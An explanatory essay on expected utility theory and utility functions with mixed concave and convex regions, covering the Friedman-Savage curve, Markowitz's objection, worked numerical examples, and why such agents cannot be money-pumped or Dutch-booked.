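# Utility functions with mixed risk attitudes: coherence and selection

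## What does it mean for a utility function to be concave in some places and convex in others?

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent who maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. When the outcomes are amounts of money, the function's shape determines how the agent treats risk. The agent turns down fair bets if the function flattens as wealth grows (concave) and seeks them out if it steepens (convex). A function that is concave over one range of wealth and convex over another gives the agent mixed risk attitudes, with risk aversion over some outcomes and risk seeking over others. Someone who insures a house and also buys lottery tickets seems to be an everyday example.

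An agent whose utility function is concave in some places and convex in others can seem confused, or at least easy to exploit. Whether it is either depends on definitions that people often mix up.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) writes lotteries in the form {20, 0.5; 100, 0.5}, which here means an even chance of ending up with 20 or with 100. Strictly speaking, a monetary outcome is the agent's total wealth after the bet, not the amount won or lost.

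If u is the utility function, the expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Why rank lotteries this way and not some other way? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, with no numbers attached, and asked what those preferences must be like for some u to represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions:

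- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. An agent with no view at all about some pair fails this.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some probability mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An agent fails this if it regards an outcome as so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth running. Many people think they are like this about death and a gain of 10 dollars, but the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill.
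- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as one that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. The agent ignores whatever the two lotteries have in common.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, Reduction, under which the agent cares only about the final probabilities of the rewards. A lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is then as good as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Other presentations assume this in the set-up instead of listing it as a separate condition.

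Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a function u whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The expected utility axioms do not restrict the shape of u over wealth. If an agent ranks lotteries by the expectation of u, the ranking satisfies the axioms whatever function from wealth to numbers u is. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of the real numbers is. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture varies continuously with the probability. Independence holds because mixing A with C gives p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C), mixing B with C gives p·EU(B) + (1 − p)·EU(C), and the C term is the same in both. None of this depends on whether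 u is concave or convex, or on more money being better, which is a mild extra assumption. So anyone who thinks mixed risk attitudes are irrational needs a reason other than a violation of these axioms.

### Bending down and bending up

A function u is concave over a range of wealth if, for any two points x and y in the range and any probability p,

u(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

A utility function u is concave if, for every lottery, the utility of getting the average amount for sure is at least the expected utility of the lottery. The graph of u then bends down, and the agent never prefers a gamble to its average. The function is convex if the inequality is reversed, in which case the graph bends up and the agent never prefers the average to the gamble. A straight line satisfies both conditions.

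Jensen's inequality extends this from two outcomes to any number. If u is concave over a range that contains every outcome of a lottery X, then E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]), where E is the expectation. If u is convex over such a range, then E[u(X)] ≥ u(E[X]). When u is concave in some places and convex in others, a lottery's outcomes can span both kinds of region, and then neither inequality is guaranteed.

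On the usual definition, which Stefánsson and Bradley give in *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2019), an agent is risk averse about a good if, for every quantity g, the agent prefers g for sure to any non-trivial lottery with expectation g. Within expected utility theory, such an agent's utility function u must be concave everywhere, and an agent whose u is concave everywhere must be risk averse (strictly so only if u has no straight segments). An agent whose u is concave in some places and convex in others is neither risk averse nor risk seeking by this definition, so its attitude to risk has to be assessed separately for each bet.

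The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. The risk premium is the lottery's expected wealth minus its certainty equivalent, which is how much expected wealth the agent would give up to be rid of the uncertainty. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) gives the example of someone who prefers one unit for sure to a fair gamble between three units and none. The gamble's expected value is 1.5 and its certainty equivalent is less than 1, so the risk premium is above 0.5. A negative premium means the agent would pay to keep the risk.

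Changing the zero or unit of u means adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, which preserves the inequalities that define concavity and convexity. Whether u is concave or convex on a given stretch is therefore a fact about the agent's choices. This would not be true if u recorded only the order of the outcomes, because any increasing transformation of u would represent that order equally well, and some of those transformations would straighten the curve or make a concave stretch convex.

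Some forum posts swap the terms "concave" and "convex". One commenter on *The Case for Convexity*, a post about utility over lotteries, complained that its "convexity" was what other sources call concavity and vice versa. The terms are easy to confuse. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a forum post that follows the standard usage, includes a complaint that the side above the curve is cave-like exactly when the function is convex. It also includes a proposal to rename the two kinds "decelerating" and "accelerating". Here, a concave u always bends down and corresponds to risk aversion.

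### A worked example

Suppose an agent's utility starts at u(0) = 0 and rises with slope 3 up to a wealth of 20, slope 1 from 20 to 60, slope 2 from 60 to 100, and slope 0.5 above 100. For each wealth level in the table, the last column gives the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that wealth for sure and a gamble that yields 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Von Neumann's method measures utility by finding these probabilities.

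| Wealth | u | Slope just above | Equally good chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 40 | 80 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 60 | 100 | 2 | 5/9 |
| 100 | 180 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent indifferent to risk would have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the middle rows of that column. The agent in the table needs better odds than those to give up a sure 20 or a sure 40, but accepts slightly worse odds to give up a sure 60.

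The slope falls at 20, rises at 60 and falls again at 100. That makes u concave from 0 to 60, convex from 20 to 100, and concave from 60 upwards. These ranges overlap where u is straight, and the agent is indifferent to a fair bet whose outcomes all lie on one straight stretch. A more realistic function would bend gradually, but straight pieces keep the arithmetic simple.

Now offer the agent a fair coin flip to win or lose 40, starting from different levels of wealth:

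| Wealth now | Wealth after the flip | Expected utility of flipping | Utility of declining | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 or 80 | 70 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 or 100 | 120 | 100 | 70 | −10 |
| 100 | 60 or 140 | 150 | 180 | 85 | 15 |

When the agent has 60, it prefers the flip to keeping its money, because the flip has an expected utility of (60 + 180)/2 = 120 and keeping the 60 has a utility of 100. When it has 40 or 100, it declines the same flip.

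The size of the bet also matters. If the stake at a wealth of 60 rises from 40 to 60, the agent ends with 0 or 120. Expected utility is now (0 + 190)/2 = 95, which is less than 100, so the agent refuses. The bigger bet reaches outside the convex region at both ends, into the steep stretch near ruin and the flat one above 100, so Jensen's inequality for convex functions no longer applies. Calling this agent "risk seeking at 60" is therefore imprecise, because it is risk seeking there only for stakes below 56.

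Economists often use a simpler utility function, u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw) with α above 0, which has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). If the agent has wealth w and faces a gamble X, the expected value of exp(−α(w + X)) is exp(−αw) times the expected value of exp(−αX). The factor exp(−αw) is the same for every gamble, so current wealth doesn't affect how the agent ranks them. With α = 0.01, the risk premium for a coin flip to win or lose 40 is about 7.8 at any level of wealth, whereas the premium for the agent in the table goes from 10 to −10 to 15 as wealth changes.

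### Curvature in the probabilities

So far we have discussed the curvature of u as a function of wealth. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries has an expected utility exactly halfway between theirs. But an agent might rank lotteries by some other rule. A preference functional V is any function that assigns a number to each whole lottery. Expected utility is one such V, and others curve as the probabilities change.

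One reason to want an alternative to expected utility is that a concave utility function seems not to distinguish between two different kinds of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility describes one coffee drinker who cannot tolerate more than one cup, and another who enjoys the second cup as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. Under expected utility theory, both must therefore have a concave utility function, although only the first gets less out of the second cup. Schwarz finds it strange that risk aversion is standardly equated with declining marginal utility for much the same reason, since somebody could value every penny equally and still avoid risk.

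The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility separates how much an agent values outcomes from its attitude to risk. With a gamble's outcomes ordered from worst to best, the gamble's value is the utility of the worst outcome plus each increase in utility from one outcome to the next, weighted by r(q). Here q is the chance of doing at least as well as the higher outcome, and r is a "risk function" with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², the agent gives less weight to good results it has only a small chance of reaching.

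A well-known pattern of choice, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, shows what the second kind of curvature can do. In Schwarz's version, the first choice is between a 20% chance of £1,000 (A) and a 19% chance of £1,200 (B), with nothing otherwise. The second is between £1,000 for sure (C) and a lottery (D) with an 80% chance of £1,000, a 19% chance of £1,200 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people choose B and C. No utility function allows that. Preferring B to A requires

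0.19·u(1200) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.2·u(1000),

and preferring C to D requires exactly the opposite. The two choices differ only in an 80% share that both options have in common, which is £0 in the first choice and £1,000 in the second, so anyone who picks B and C violates independence.

If r(q) = q² and u(x) = x, A is worth 0.2² × 1000 = 40 and B is worth 0.19² × 1200 = 43.3, so the agent picks B. C is worth 1,000 and D is worth 0.99² × 1000 + 0.19² × 200 = 987.3, so the agent picks C. Because u is linear, all the caution comes from how r treats probabilities.

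The agent in the worked example, by contrast, has a u with three bends but a V that is linear in the probabilities, so it satisfies independence and would never choose both B and C. The word "convex" can be confusing here, because a convex u goes with seeking risk while a convex r, such as q², goes with avoiding it. A curved V can also satisfy independence. For example, squaring the expected utility of every lottery in the worked example gives a V that is no longer linear in the probabilities but ranks all the lotteries as before. V violates independence only when no order-preserving change to its values would make it linear.

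### Sure losses and expected losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose somebody will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets takes in £1.20 and pays out £1 whether or not it rains.

A money pump is a sequence of trades after which the agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a new professor who prefers an assistant post to a full professorship because it pays more. The professor also prefers an associate post to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less pay. A corrupt dean charges 20 dollars for each swap, so after three swaps the professor holds the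 original contract and is 60 dollars poorer.

That version fails if the professor knows what is coming, because the professor would make the first swap and then stop. Gustafsson counts a money-pump argument as compelling only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, and a version with the offers in a different order meets that standard. The dean first offers to end the matter for a small fee, leaving the professor with the full professorship. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap the full professorship for the associate post, and if the professor refuses again, for the assistant post. The professor would accept that last swap and, foreseeing this, would take the associate post when it is offered. Refusing to pay therefore leads to the associate post, so the professor pays, preferring the full professorship minus a small fee.

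First-order stochastic dominance can identify a bad choice without a sequence of trades. Lottery L dominates lottery M if, for every level of wealth, L gives at least as great a chance as M of ending above that level, and for some level a greater one. For example, an even chance of 20 or 100 dominates an even chance of 15 or 95. Any expected-utility maximiser who always prefers more money to less will choose L over M. This is because L's advantage in expected utility is the sum, over all levels of wealth, of the slope of u times the extra chance L gives of ending above that level. The slopes in the worked example are 3, 1, 2 and 0.5. They fall, rise and fall again, but all are positive, so this agent never picks a dominated lottery when the better one is also available.

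It will, however, pick lotteries that lose money on average. At a wealth of 60, it would pay a fee of up to 8 to take the fair flip for 40. With a fee of 5, it ends with 15 or 95, for an expected utility of (45 + 170)/2 = 107.5, against 100 for keeping 60. Its expected wealth drops from 60 to 55, but the loss is not certain. Half the time the agent ends up 35 richer, so keeping 60 does not dominate the lottery. Risk-averse agents also give up expected wealth when they pay to get rid of a risk. If the same agent's entire wealth were an even chance of 0 or 40, it would sell that chance for 14, although the average is 20.

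## Why would anyone have such a utility function?

Many people buy insurance, which reduces their risk, and also buy lottery tickets, which add to it. They lose money on average on both, since insurers and lotteries have to cover their costs. If more money is always better, an agent whose utility function u is concave everywhere will never buy the lottery ticket, and an agent whose u is convex everywhere will never buy the insurance.

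### Friedman and Savage's curve

Earlier economists mostly assumed that each extra unit of money brings less utility than the one before. Alfred Marshall saw that nobody with such a utility function would gamble, and concluded that gamblers were not maximising utility. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), still treated gamblers as maximising utility but dropped the assumption that extra money always brings less of it. They proposed a u that is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at high wealth. The agent in the worked example has such a u.

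Suppose this agent has 40, which has a utility of 80, and there is a 10% chance that a fire destroys all of it. Without insurance, its expected utility is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72. Having 32 for certain also has a utility of 72, so the agent would pay up to 8 for full insurance, although the expected loss is only 4.

Without the risk of fire, the same agent would buy a ticket that costs 5 and has a 5% chance of paying 65, even though the ticket pays only 3.25 on average. Buying it leaves the agent with 35 or 100, for an expected utility of 0.95 × 75 + 0.05 × 180 = 80.25, which is slightly more than the 80 it gets by not buying.

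The agent will even buy both the insurance and the ticket if the premium is low enough. At a premium of 4.50, insurance alone leaves it with a sure 35.50 and a utility of 75.5. Adding the ticket leaves it with 30.50 or 95.50, for an expected utility of 75.525. If the premium is above 5, it buys only the insurance, because even winning the prize would leave it too far short of 100.

At 40, the agent insures because a large loss would drop it into the steep stretch below 20. It buys the ticket because a large win would take it up the steep stretch between 60 and 100, and it would lose little otherwise. It turns down a fair coin flip for 40 because a win would take it only halfway up that stretch and a loss would leave it with nothing.

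### Markowitz's objection

Harry Markowitz objected in *The Utility of Wealth* (1952) that this kind of curve also predicts bets that hardly anybody makes. The agent in the worked example, when it has 60, would pay up to 8 for a coin flip between 20 and 100. If people had such a curve, those of middling wealth would be eager to stake two-thirds of their wealth on a coin flip, even at somewhat unfair odds. An agent with 10 or 150 gains nothing from a fair bet of any size, but both poor and rich people gamble.

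Markowitz's solution was to move the bends. A talk abstract from the Oxford Mathematical Institute says his utility function depends on how far wealth is from its customary level and has both a ceiling and a floor. The function must therefore eventually flatten as gains or losses grow, which makes it concave for large gains and convex for large losses. Closer to customary wealth, Markowitz had it bend the other way, so it is convex for small gains and concave for small losses.

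His evidence was an informal survey. *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis* reports that respondents preferred a 1 in 10 chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents, but preferred a sure $1 million to a 1 in 10 chance of $10 million. With losses they did the reverse, avoiding risk when the losses were small and seeking it when they were large.

Markowitz also assumed that a loss lowers utility by more than an equal gain raises it. Someone at their customary wealth then refuses every bet with equal chances of winning or losing the same amount, but may still buy a ticket that costs little and could pay a lot. Since the bends move with customary wealth, the same is true of rich and poor people.

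Such a person may not have a fixed u over total wealth. A wealth of 100 could lie in a convex region for someone used to 90 and in a concave region for the same person a few years later. Psychologists' S-shaped value functions raise the same problem, because they also bend at a reference point. Markowitz's idea could also explain too much. According to the Oxford abstract, a general class of functions built on it is too broad to have interesting testable implications, although various subclasses do have them.

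### Gambling out of the convex region

Markowitz's objection can be stated precisely using the concave envelope of u, which is the lowest concave function that is never below u. A string stretched tight over the top of the graph would trace this envelope, bridging any dip.

In the worked example the string leaves the graph at a wealth of 20, where u is 60, and meets it again at 100, where u is 180. Between those points the envelope is a straight line with a slope of (180 − 60)/(100 − 20) = 1.5, so

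û(w) = 60 + 1.5(w − 20) for w from 20 to 100,

where û is the envelope. Elsewhere û and u are the same. The line is the right bridge because u is steeper than 1.5 just below 20 and flatter than 1.5 just above 100, so adding it leaves no upward bend.

An agent with wealth w in this range can reach the envelope with one fair gamble. It ends with wealth 100 with probability (w − 20)/80 and 20 otherwise. Its expected wealth is still w, and its expected utility is û(w).

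No fair gamble does better. If X is the agent's wealth after any fair gamble, so that E[X] = w, then

E[u(X)] ≤ E[û(X)] ≤ û(w).

The first inequality holds because û is nowhere below u. The second is Jensen's inequality for a concave function.

| Wealth now | u | û | Chance of ending at 100 in the best fair gamble | Sure wealth that is equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
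| 40 | 80 | 90 | 1/4 | 50 |
| 60 | 100 | 120 | 1/2 | 70 |
| 80 | 140 | 150 | 3/4 | 85 |
| 100 | 180 | 180 | 1 | 100 |

Once the agent is at 20 or 100, u and û are equal and it gains nothing from further fair bets. So if fair gambles of every size are available, no agent with this u stays between 20 and 100. If u is smooth instead of having corners, the string touches it at two points inside the concave regions, so the range that agents leave is somewhat wider than the convex region.

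An agent that can always make a fair bet afterwards should judge any other risk by û, which is concave. At a wealth of 40, it would now pay up to 6 to insure against the fire, less than 8 but still more than the expected loss. It would refuse the lottery ticket, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 82.5 + 0.05 × 180 = 87.4 on the envelope, against 90 for not buying. An agent with Friedman and Savage's curve therefore buys unfair tickets only if it can't get fair ones.

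This defence partly works, because real lotteries and casinos offer bad odds. But an agent at 60 that would pay 8 for a flip is not very sensitive to the odds. If many people had this u, we should see far fewer of them in the middle of the range than at its ends.

### Saving and borrowing instead

In *The Marginal Utility of Income Does Not Increase* (1980), Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott argued that even an agent whose utility function has a convex region has no reason to gamble if it can save and borrow freely. Suppose the agent earns 60 a year, and u now gives the utility of what it spends in a year. If it spends 60 every year, it gets a utility of 100 a year. If it alternates between spending 20 and 100, it averages 120 a year. A yearly coin flip between 20 and 100 would give the same average, but with risk. Alternating costs nothing if the bank neither pays nor charges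 interest, whereas a casino takes a cut.

The argument also gives us reason to doubt that people's utility follows such a curve. Few people scrimp and splurge in alternate years, though many could. If their utility had a large convex region, we would expect more of them to do so.

Roger Hartley and Lisa Farrell replied in *Can expected utility theory explain gambling?* (2002) that saving and borrowing do not generally remove the demand for gambles. If the interest rate equals the rate of time preference (the rate at which an agent discounts later utility), agents want to gamble unless their income takes one of a finite number of values.

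A two-year life with no interest and no discounting shows how this can happen. An agent that earns 60 a year can spend 20 in one year and 100 in the other. An agent that earns 40 a year has 80 in total, so it cannot put both years at the ends of the range. By moving money between years, it can reach an average utility of at most 80, for example by spending 20 and then 60, which is no better than spending 40 each year. Instead, it could bet 40 of its lifetime income on a fair coin. If it wins, it has 120 and spends 20 and 100. If it loses, it has 40 and spends 20 each year. The bet gives it an average utility of 90, which is the value of the envelope at 40. The only incomes between 20 and 100 that leave it with no reason to bet are 20, 60 and 100. A longer life would add more such incomes, and the gaps between them would shrink.

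This agent bets only once, though, and then follows its savings plan. When the interest rate differs from the rate of time preference, the agent wants to gamble over a range of incomes, but Hartley and Farrell accept that their basic account does not explain repeated gambling in either case. Repeated gambling requires a further market imperfection. They show that it can occur if the rate of time preference lies between the rate the agent earns on savings and the higher rate it pays on loans.

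Suppose the agent earns 60 in each of two years and weights next year's utility 0.8 times as much as this year's, a time preference rate of 25%. Savings earn no interest, and a loan of 30 costs 40 to repay.

| Plan | Utility this year | Utility next year | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 60 each year | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| Save 40, then spend it | 60 | 180 | 204 |
| Borrow 30, then repay 40 | 160 | 60 | 208 |
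| Flip a fair coin for 40 each year | 120 (expected) | 120 (expected) | 216 |

An impatient agent prefers flipping the coin to saving, which makes it wait for its good year, and to borrowing, which is expensive. It would keep flipping even if it had to pay about 1.7 each time. Most people earn less on their savings than they pay on their loans, so Hartley and Farrell's condition is not unusual. But borrowing is an alternative to gambling, so an agent who can borrow cheaply will only accept odds that are much less unfair than the original curve suggests.

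### Convex regions that come from circumstances

So far we have treated the convex region as a matter of taste. Evolution might have given people such a taste, but several economists have tried to derive the region from the circumstances of people who are risk averse about consumption.

Appelbaum and Katz (1981), in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, thought Friedman and Savage's curve was ad hoc, because tastes can technically account for any behaviour. They started from the fact that people with little wealth often can't borrow or invest on good terms. Lenders want collateral, and the fixed costs of finding and making a good investment use up the returns on a small one.

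In their model, an agent invests assets A at a rate of return R(A) and ends with final wealth W = A(1 + R(A)). The rate is constant when A is small, rises over a middle range as more assets open up better opportunities, and is constant again once the agent has full access. Utility U is concave in final wealth. The utility of the assets themselves is V(A) = U(A(1 + R(A))), and differentiating twice gives

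V″ = U″·(1 + R + AR′)² + U′·(2R′ + AR″).

Here V is a function of assets and does not rank whole lotteries. The first term is negative because the agent is risk averse. The second is zero where R is constant, but can be positive where R is rising. If the second term outweighs the first, V is convex in the middle and concave on both sides. Even if it doesn't, V suddenly gets steeper where R starts to rise, and this upward kink makes some fair gambles attractive.

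The effect is easier to see in a cruder version, where the rate of return jumps suddenly. Let U be the square root of final wealth, which is concave everywhere. Assets below 50 earn nothing, but anyone with 50 or more can make an investment that doubles their money. A person with 36 has a utility of 6 if they do nothing. They could instead take a fair gamble with a 44% chance of ending with assets of 50 and a 56% chance of ending with 25. The 50 would become 100, so the expected utility is 0.44 × 10 + 0.56 × 5 = 7.2. The person therefore gambles, despite being averse to every risk in final wealth. An observer who saw the bets but not the investment would conclude that the person liked risk.

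The same market limits also weaken Bailey, Olson and Wonnacott's argument, which depends on easy borrowing. Somebody who could borrow 14 cheaply would do so and invest it, and would not need to gamble.

Some goods can have a similar effect because nobody can buy half of one. Larry Jones's *A Note on the Joint Occurrence of Insurance and Gambling* (2008) gives the examples of retiring and buying a holiday home. In the note, winning a lottery makes someone rich enough to do these things, while the very poor and the very rich do not gamble. Ng Yew Kwang had already published the basic idea in 1965.

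Suppose a house costs 64 and adds 6 to utility, and the utility of the money left over is again its square root. Someone with 68 gets a utility of √68 ≈ 8.25 without the house and √4 + 6 = 8 with it. If they bet 32 on a fair coin flip, they end up either with 36 and no house, for a utility of 6, or with 100, which lets them buy the house and keep 36, for a utility of 12. The bet's average utility is 9, which is higher than that of either option without the bet.

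Jones also gives two examples in which this reasoning can fail, one where time is continuous and one where the good comes in a continuous range of qualities. These probably matter because a person who can have the house for part of the year, or buy a slightly worse one for slightly less, faces a smaller jump. The first example is close to the alternate-years argument.

A third kind of explanation is based on status. Friedman and Savage suggested that the two concave regions might correspond to two social classes, and the convex region to the move from one to the other. Arthur Robson's *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk* (1992) makes utility depend on a person's rank in the distribution of wealth as well as on their wealth.

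In a simple version, total utility is v(w) + s·F(w), where v is concave, F(w) is the share of people with less wealth than w, and s is how much rank matters. The slope of this sum is v′(w) + s·f(w), where f(w) measures how many people have about that much wealth. Where s·f(w) rises faster than v′(w) falls, the slope rises and utility is convex. This happens just below the most crowded part of the distribution, where a small gain moves a person past many others. Above that part, both terms fall and utility is concave again. The convex region depends on everyone else's wealth, so it can shrink or move if the people inside it gamble and spread out.

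### Do fitted curves predict what people do?

Daniel Friedman (not Milton) and Sunder (2011), in *Risky Curves*, are sceptical of explaining choices with utility curves. They accept that one can always find a curve that fits a given set of consistent choices, but they ask whether a curve fitted to one set of choices predicts the same person's choices in a new situation better than naive extrapolation does. After reviewing 60 years of studies, they conclude that nobody has yet found a curve that does.

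In a 1955 study, Edwards estimated utility functions for five male undergraduates and predicted their later choices between bets far better than chance. But the estimated functions were nearly straight, and most of the predictive success came from separate curves that he had fitted to the students' subjective probabilities.

The studies of farmers are more discouraging. Binswanger asked over 100 farmers in India to choose among eight even-odds bets, which ranged from a sure 50 points to a coin flip between 0 and 200. Wealth, schooling, age and caste had no significant effect on measured risk aversion, but luck in earlier rounds did. Sillers ran a roughly similar experiment with farmers in the Philippines. Neither could use the fitted curves to predict whether a farmer would adopt the new techniques of the "green revolution", the risky choice they cared about. Studies in El Salvador and Thailand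 were no more successful.

Measured attitudes also shift with the details of the task. In a study of 178 students in South Carolina, the order of the high-stakes and low-stakes rounds had the largest influence on measured risk aversion. In another experiment, people moved towards risk neutrality when the experimenters displayed the expected value of each bet. In one survey that Friedman and Sunder cite, only half of the 24 findings supported the familiar claim that women are more risk averse than men.

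The small laboratory bets are weak evidence against Friedman and Savage's curve in particular, because their curve bends over large changes in wealth. The agent in the worked example, which has 40, is indifferent to any fair coin flip for less than 20, so an experimenter with a modest budget would record it as risk neutral. One would expect such an agent to produce nearly straight functions like Edwards's. The farmers' choice of technique is harder to dismiss, since it was a real decision about their livelihood.

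Friedman and Sunder prefer to start from the opportunities people face, which an outsider can at least hope to observe. Appelbaum and Katz's model fits this approach well, and it gives a way to tell whether someone gambles because of their circumstances or their tastes. Someone who gambles to meet a lender's collateral requirement should lose interest once they can get the loan, whereas someone with a taste for risk over that range of final wealth should keep gambling.

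## Can an expected-utility maximiser with such a utility function be exploited?

Suppose an agent pays to take on risk when it has 60, and pays to get rid of risk when it has 40 or 100. If it maximises expected utility and keeps track of what it already holds, a trader cannot guarantee a profit by selling it a gamble, then insurance, then another gamble, and charging a little each time. The trader can still make money from the agent on average, and the shape of the utility function u determines how much.

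### Why no sequence of trades guarantees a loss

Suppose the agent starts with wealth w, and a trader offers it one trade after another, any of which it can refuse. The agent judges each trade against its current holdings, including every bet it has already taken, and accepts only if the trade doesn't lower its expected utility. Let Wₖ be the agent's final wealth if trading stops after the kth trade, which may depend on how some coins land. Then

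u(w) ≤ E[u(W₁)] ≤ E[u(W₂)] ≤ … ≤ E[u(Wₙ)].

Suppose that the n trades together lose the agent money whatever happens, so that Wₙ is less than w in every case. Since u is increasing, u(Wₙ) is also less than u(w) in every case, so its expectation is less than u(w). This contradicts the line above, so the agent must have refused at least one of the trades.

The proof assumes that u increases with wealth and that the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities. It does not depend on the curvature of u.

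The same reasoning applies if the agent starts with a risky holding, such as a house that might burn down. No series of trades can leave it worse off in every case than if it had never traded. The reasoning also applies if some bets pay out before the trader makes the next offer. The news changes the agent's probabilities, but the average of its possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each piece of news was, equals its old ones. A policy of accepting only trades that look good after the news therefore also looks good beforehand.

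This rules out both kinds of money pump that the forum post *Money pumping* distinguishes, since either would lower the agent's expected utility. A strong pump returns the agent to its original holdings, minus a fee, without any lottery paying out, so the trader can run it repeatedly. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, minus a fee, and lotteries may pay out along the way.

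An agent that thinks ahead is just as safe, since one of its options is to refuse everything. It also never needs to pay a trader to go away, as the professor with cyclic preferences did, because its later choices will maximise the same expectation as its present ones. (Agents that violate independence can lack this protection.)

The proof assumes that the trading stops. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an endless series of offers in which each trade gives the agent a little more money, but anyone who accepts them all has to give everything back and pay a fee. An agent that only compares each offer with its current holdings would accept every one and lose money. Gustafsson argues that an agent with foresight can avoid this. If it is going to accept all the later offers, accepting the first means paying the fee, so it should refuse the first. It therefore can't be rationally required to accept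 them all. The setup assumes only that the agent prefers more money to less, so it is as much a problem for an agent with a straight u as for one whose u bends.

A trader who secretly knows how the coin will land can also profit from the agent every time. Gustafsson doesn't count this as a sign of irrationality, because anyone can lose money to somebody who knows more than they do.

The requirement about probabilities matters. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, a post on a philosophy blog, discusses an example from Brian Hedden with three possible states of the world. The agent has confidence 0.8 that one of the first two states is actual and 0 that the third is. It also has confidence 0.7 in the first and 0 that one of the last two is actual. These confidences violate the probability axioms. Option A has a utility of 78 in the first state and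 77 in the others, while option B has 74 in the first two states and 75 in the third. A is better in every state, yet the agent calculates an expected utility of 0.7 × 78 = 54.6 for A and 0.8 × 74 = 59.2 for B.

The post proves that an agent avoids all mistakes of this kind if and only if its degrees of belief are probabilities, or probabilities scaled down by a common factor. The theorem is about utilities, so it holds whatever shape u has as a function of money.

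### Two good bets that make a bad pair

An apparent counterexample involves the agent in the worked example, which has 60, and a trader who offers it two bets on the same coin. Bet X pays the agent 40 on heads and costs it 41 on tails. Bet Y costs the agent 41 on heads and pays it 40 on tails.

| Bets held | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 100 |
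| X | 100 | 19 | 118.5 |
| Y | 19 | 100 | 118.5 |
| X and Y | 59 | 59 | 99 |

These two bets don't work as a Dutch book against this agent, even though each is attractive by itself and together they lose 1 for sure. Once the agent has taken X, it will refuse Y, because Y would lower its expected utility from 118.5 to 99. It would accept Y only if the trader added a payment of at least 10.25, which would leave it with a sure 69.25 or more. It would also refuse the two bets as a package, because they would lower its utility from 100 to 99.

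The trader can't get around this by selling tickets at the agent's own prices. When the agent has 60, it will pay up to 48 for a ticket worth 80 on heads, and the same for a ticket worth 80 on tails. A trader who sold both at those prices would collect 96 and pay out 80. But once the agent has paid 48 for the heads ticket, it has either 92 or 12, with an expected utility of 100. Adding the tails ticket would give it the same wealth either way, and it will pay only 32 for that, so the trader collects 80 in total and pays out 80.

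In 1986 Frederic Schick criticised Dutch book and money-pump arguments for assuming that the value of several bets taken together is the sum of their separate values. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, illustrates the objection with someone who has $2, needs $1 for the bus and would rather take a $6 cab. This person will risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, and would make the same bet on a five. They would accept either bet alone but not both, because losing both would mean walking home.

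Armendt's main reply is that the bets should pay in value instead of money. In the worked example, X changes the agent's utility by +80 or −43, and Y by −43 or +80. If the bets paid these amounts in utility, holding both would add 37 for certain, and the agent would be right to take them. The problem comes from adding up utilities when the bets pay in money.

Armendt also argues that the natural reasons for doubting that the values of bets add up are reasons for doubting that an agent's betting odds stay the same as the stakes grow. The odds of the agent here do change with the stakes. It will pay 60% of the prize for a ticket that pays 80 on heads, but only 48% for one that pays 120. If its wealth were 40, it would pay only 45% for the ticket that pays 80. Someone who mistook the 60% price for a degree of belief would conclude that the agent is 60% confident of heads and 60% confident of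 tails, when it is 50% confident of each.

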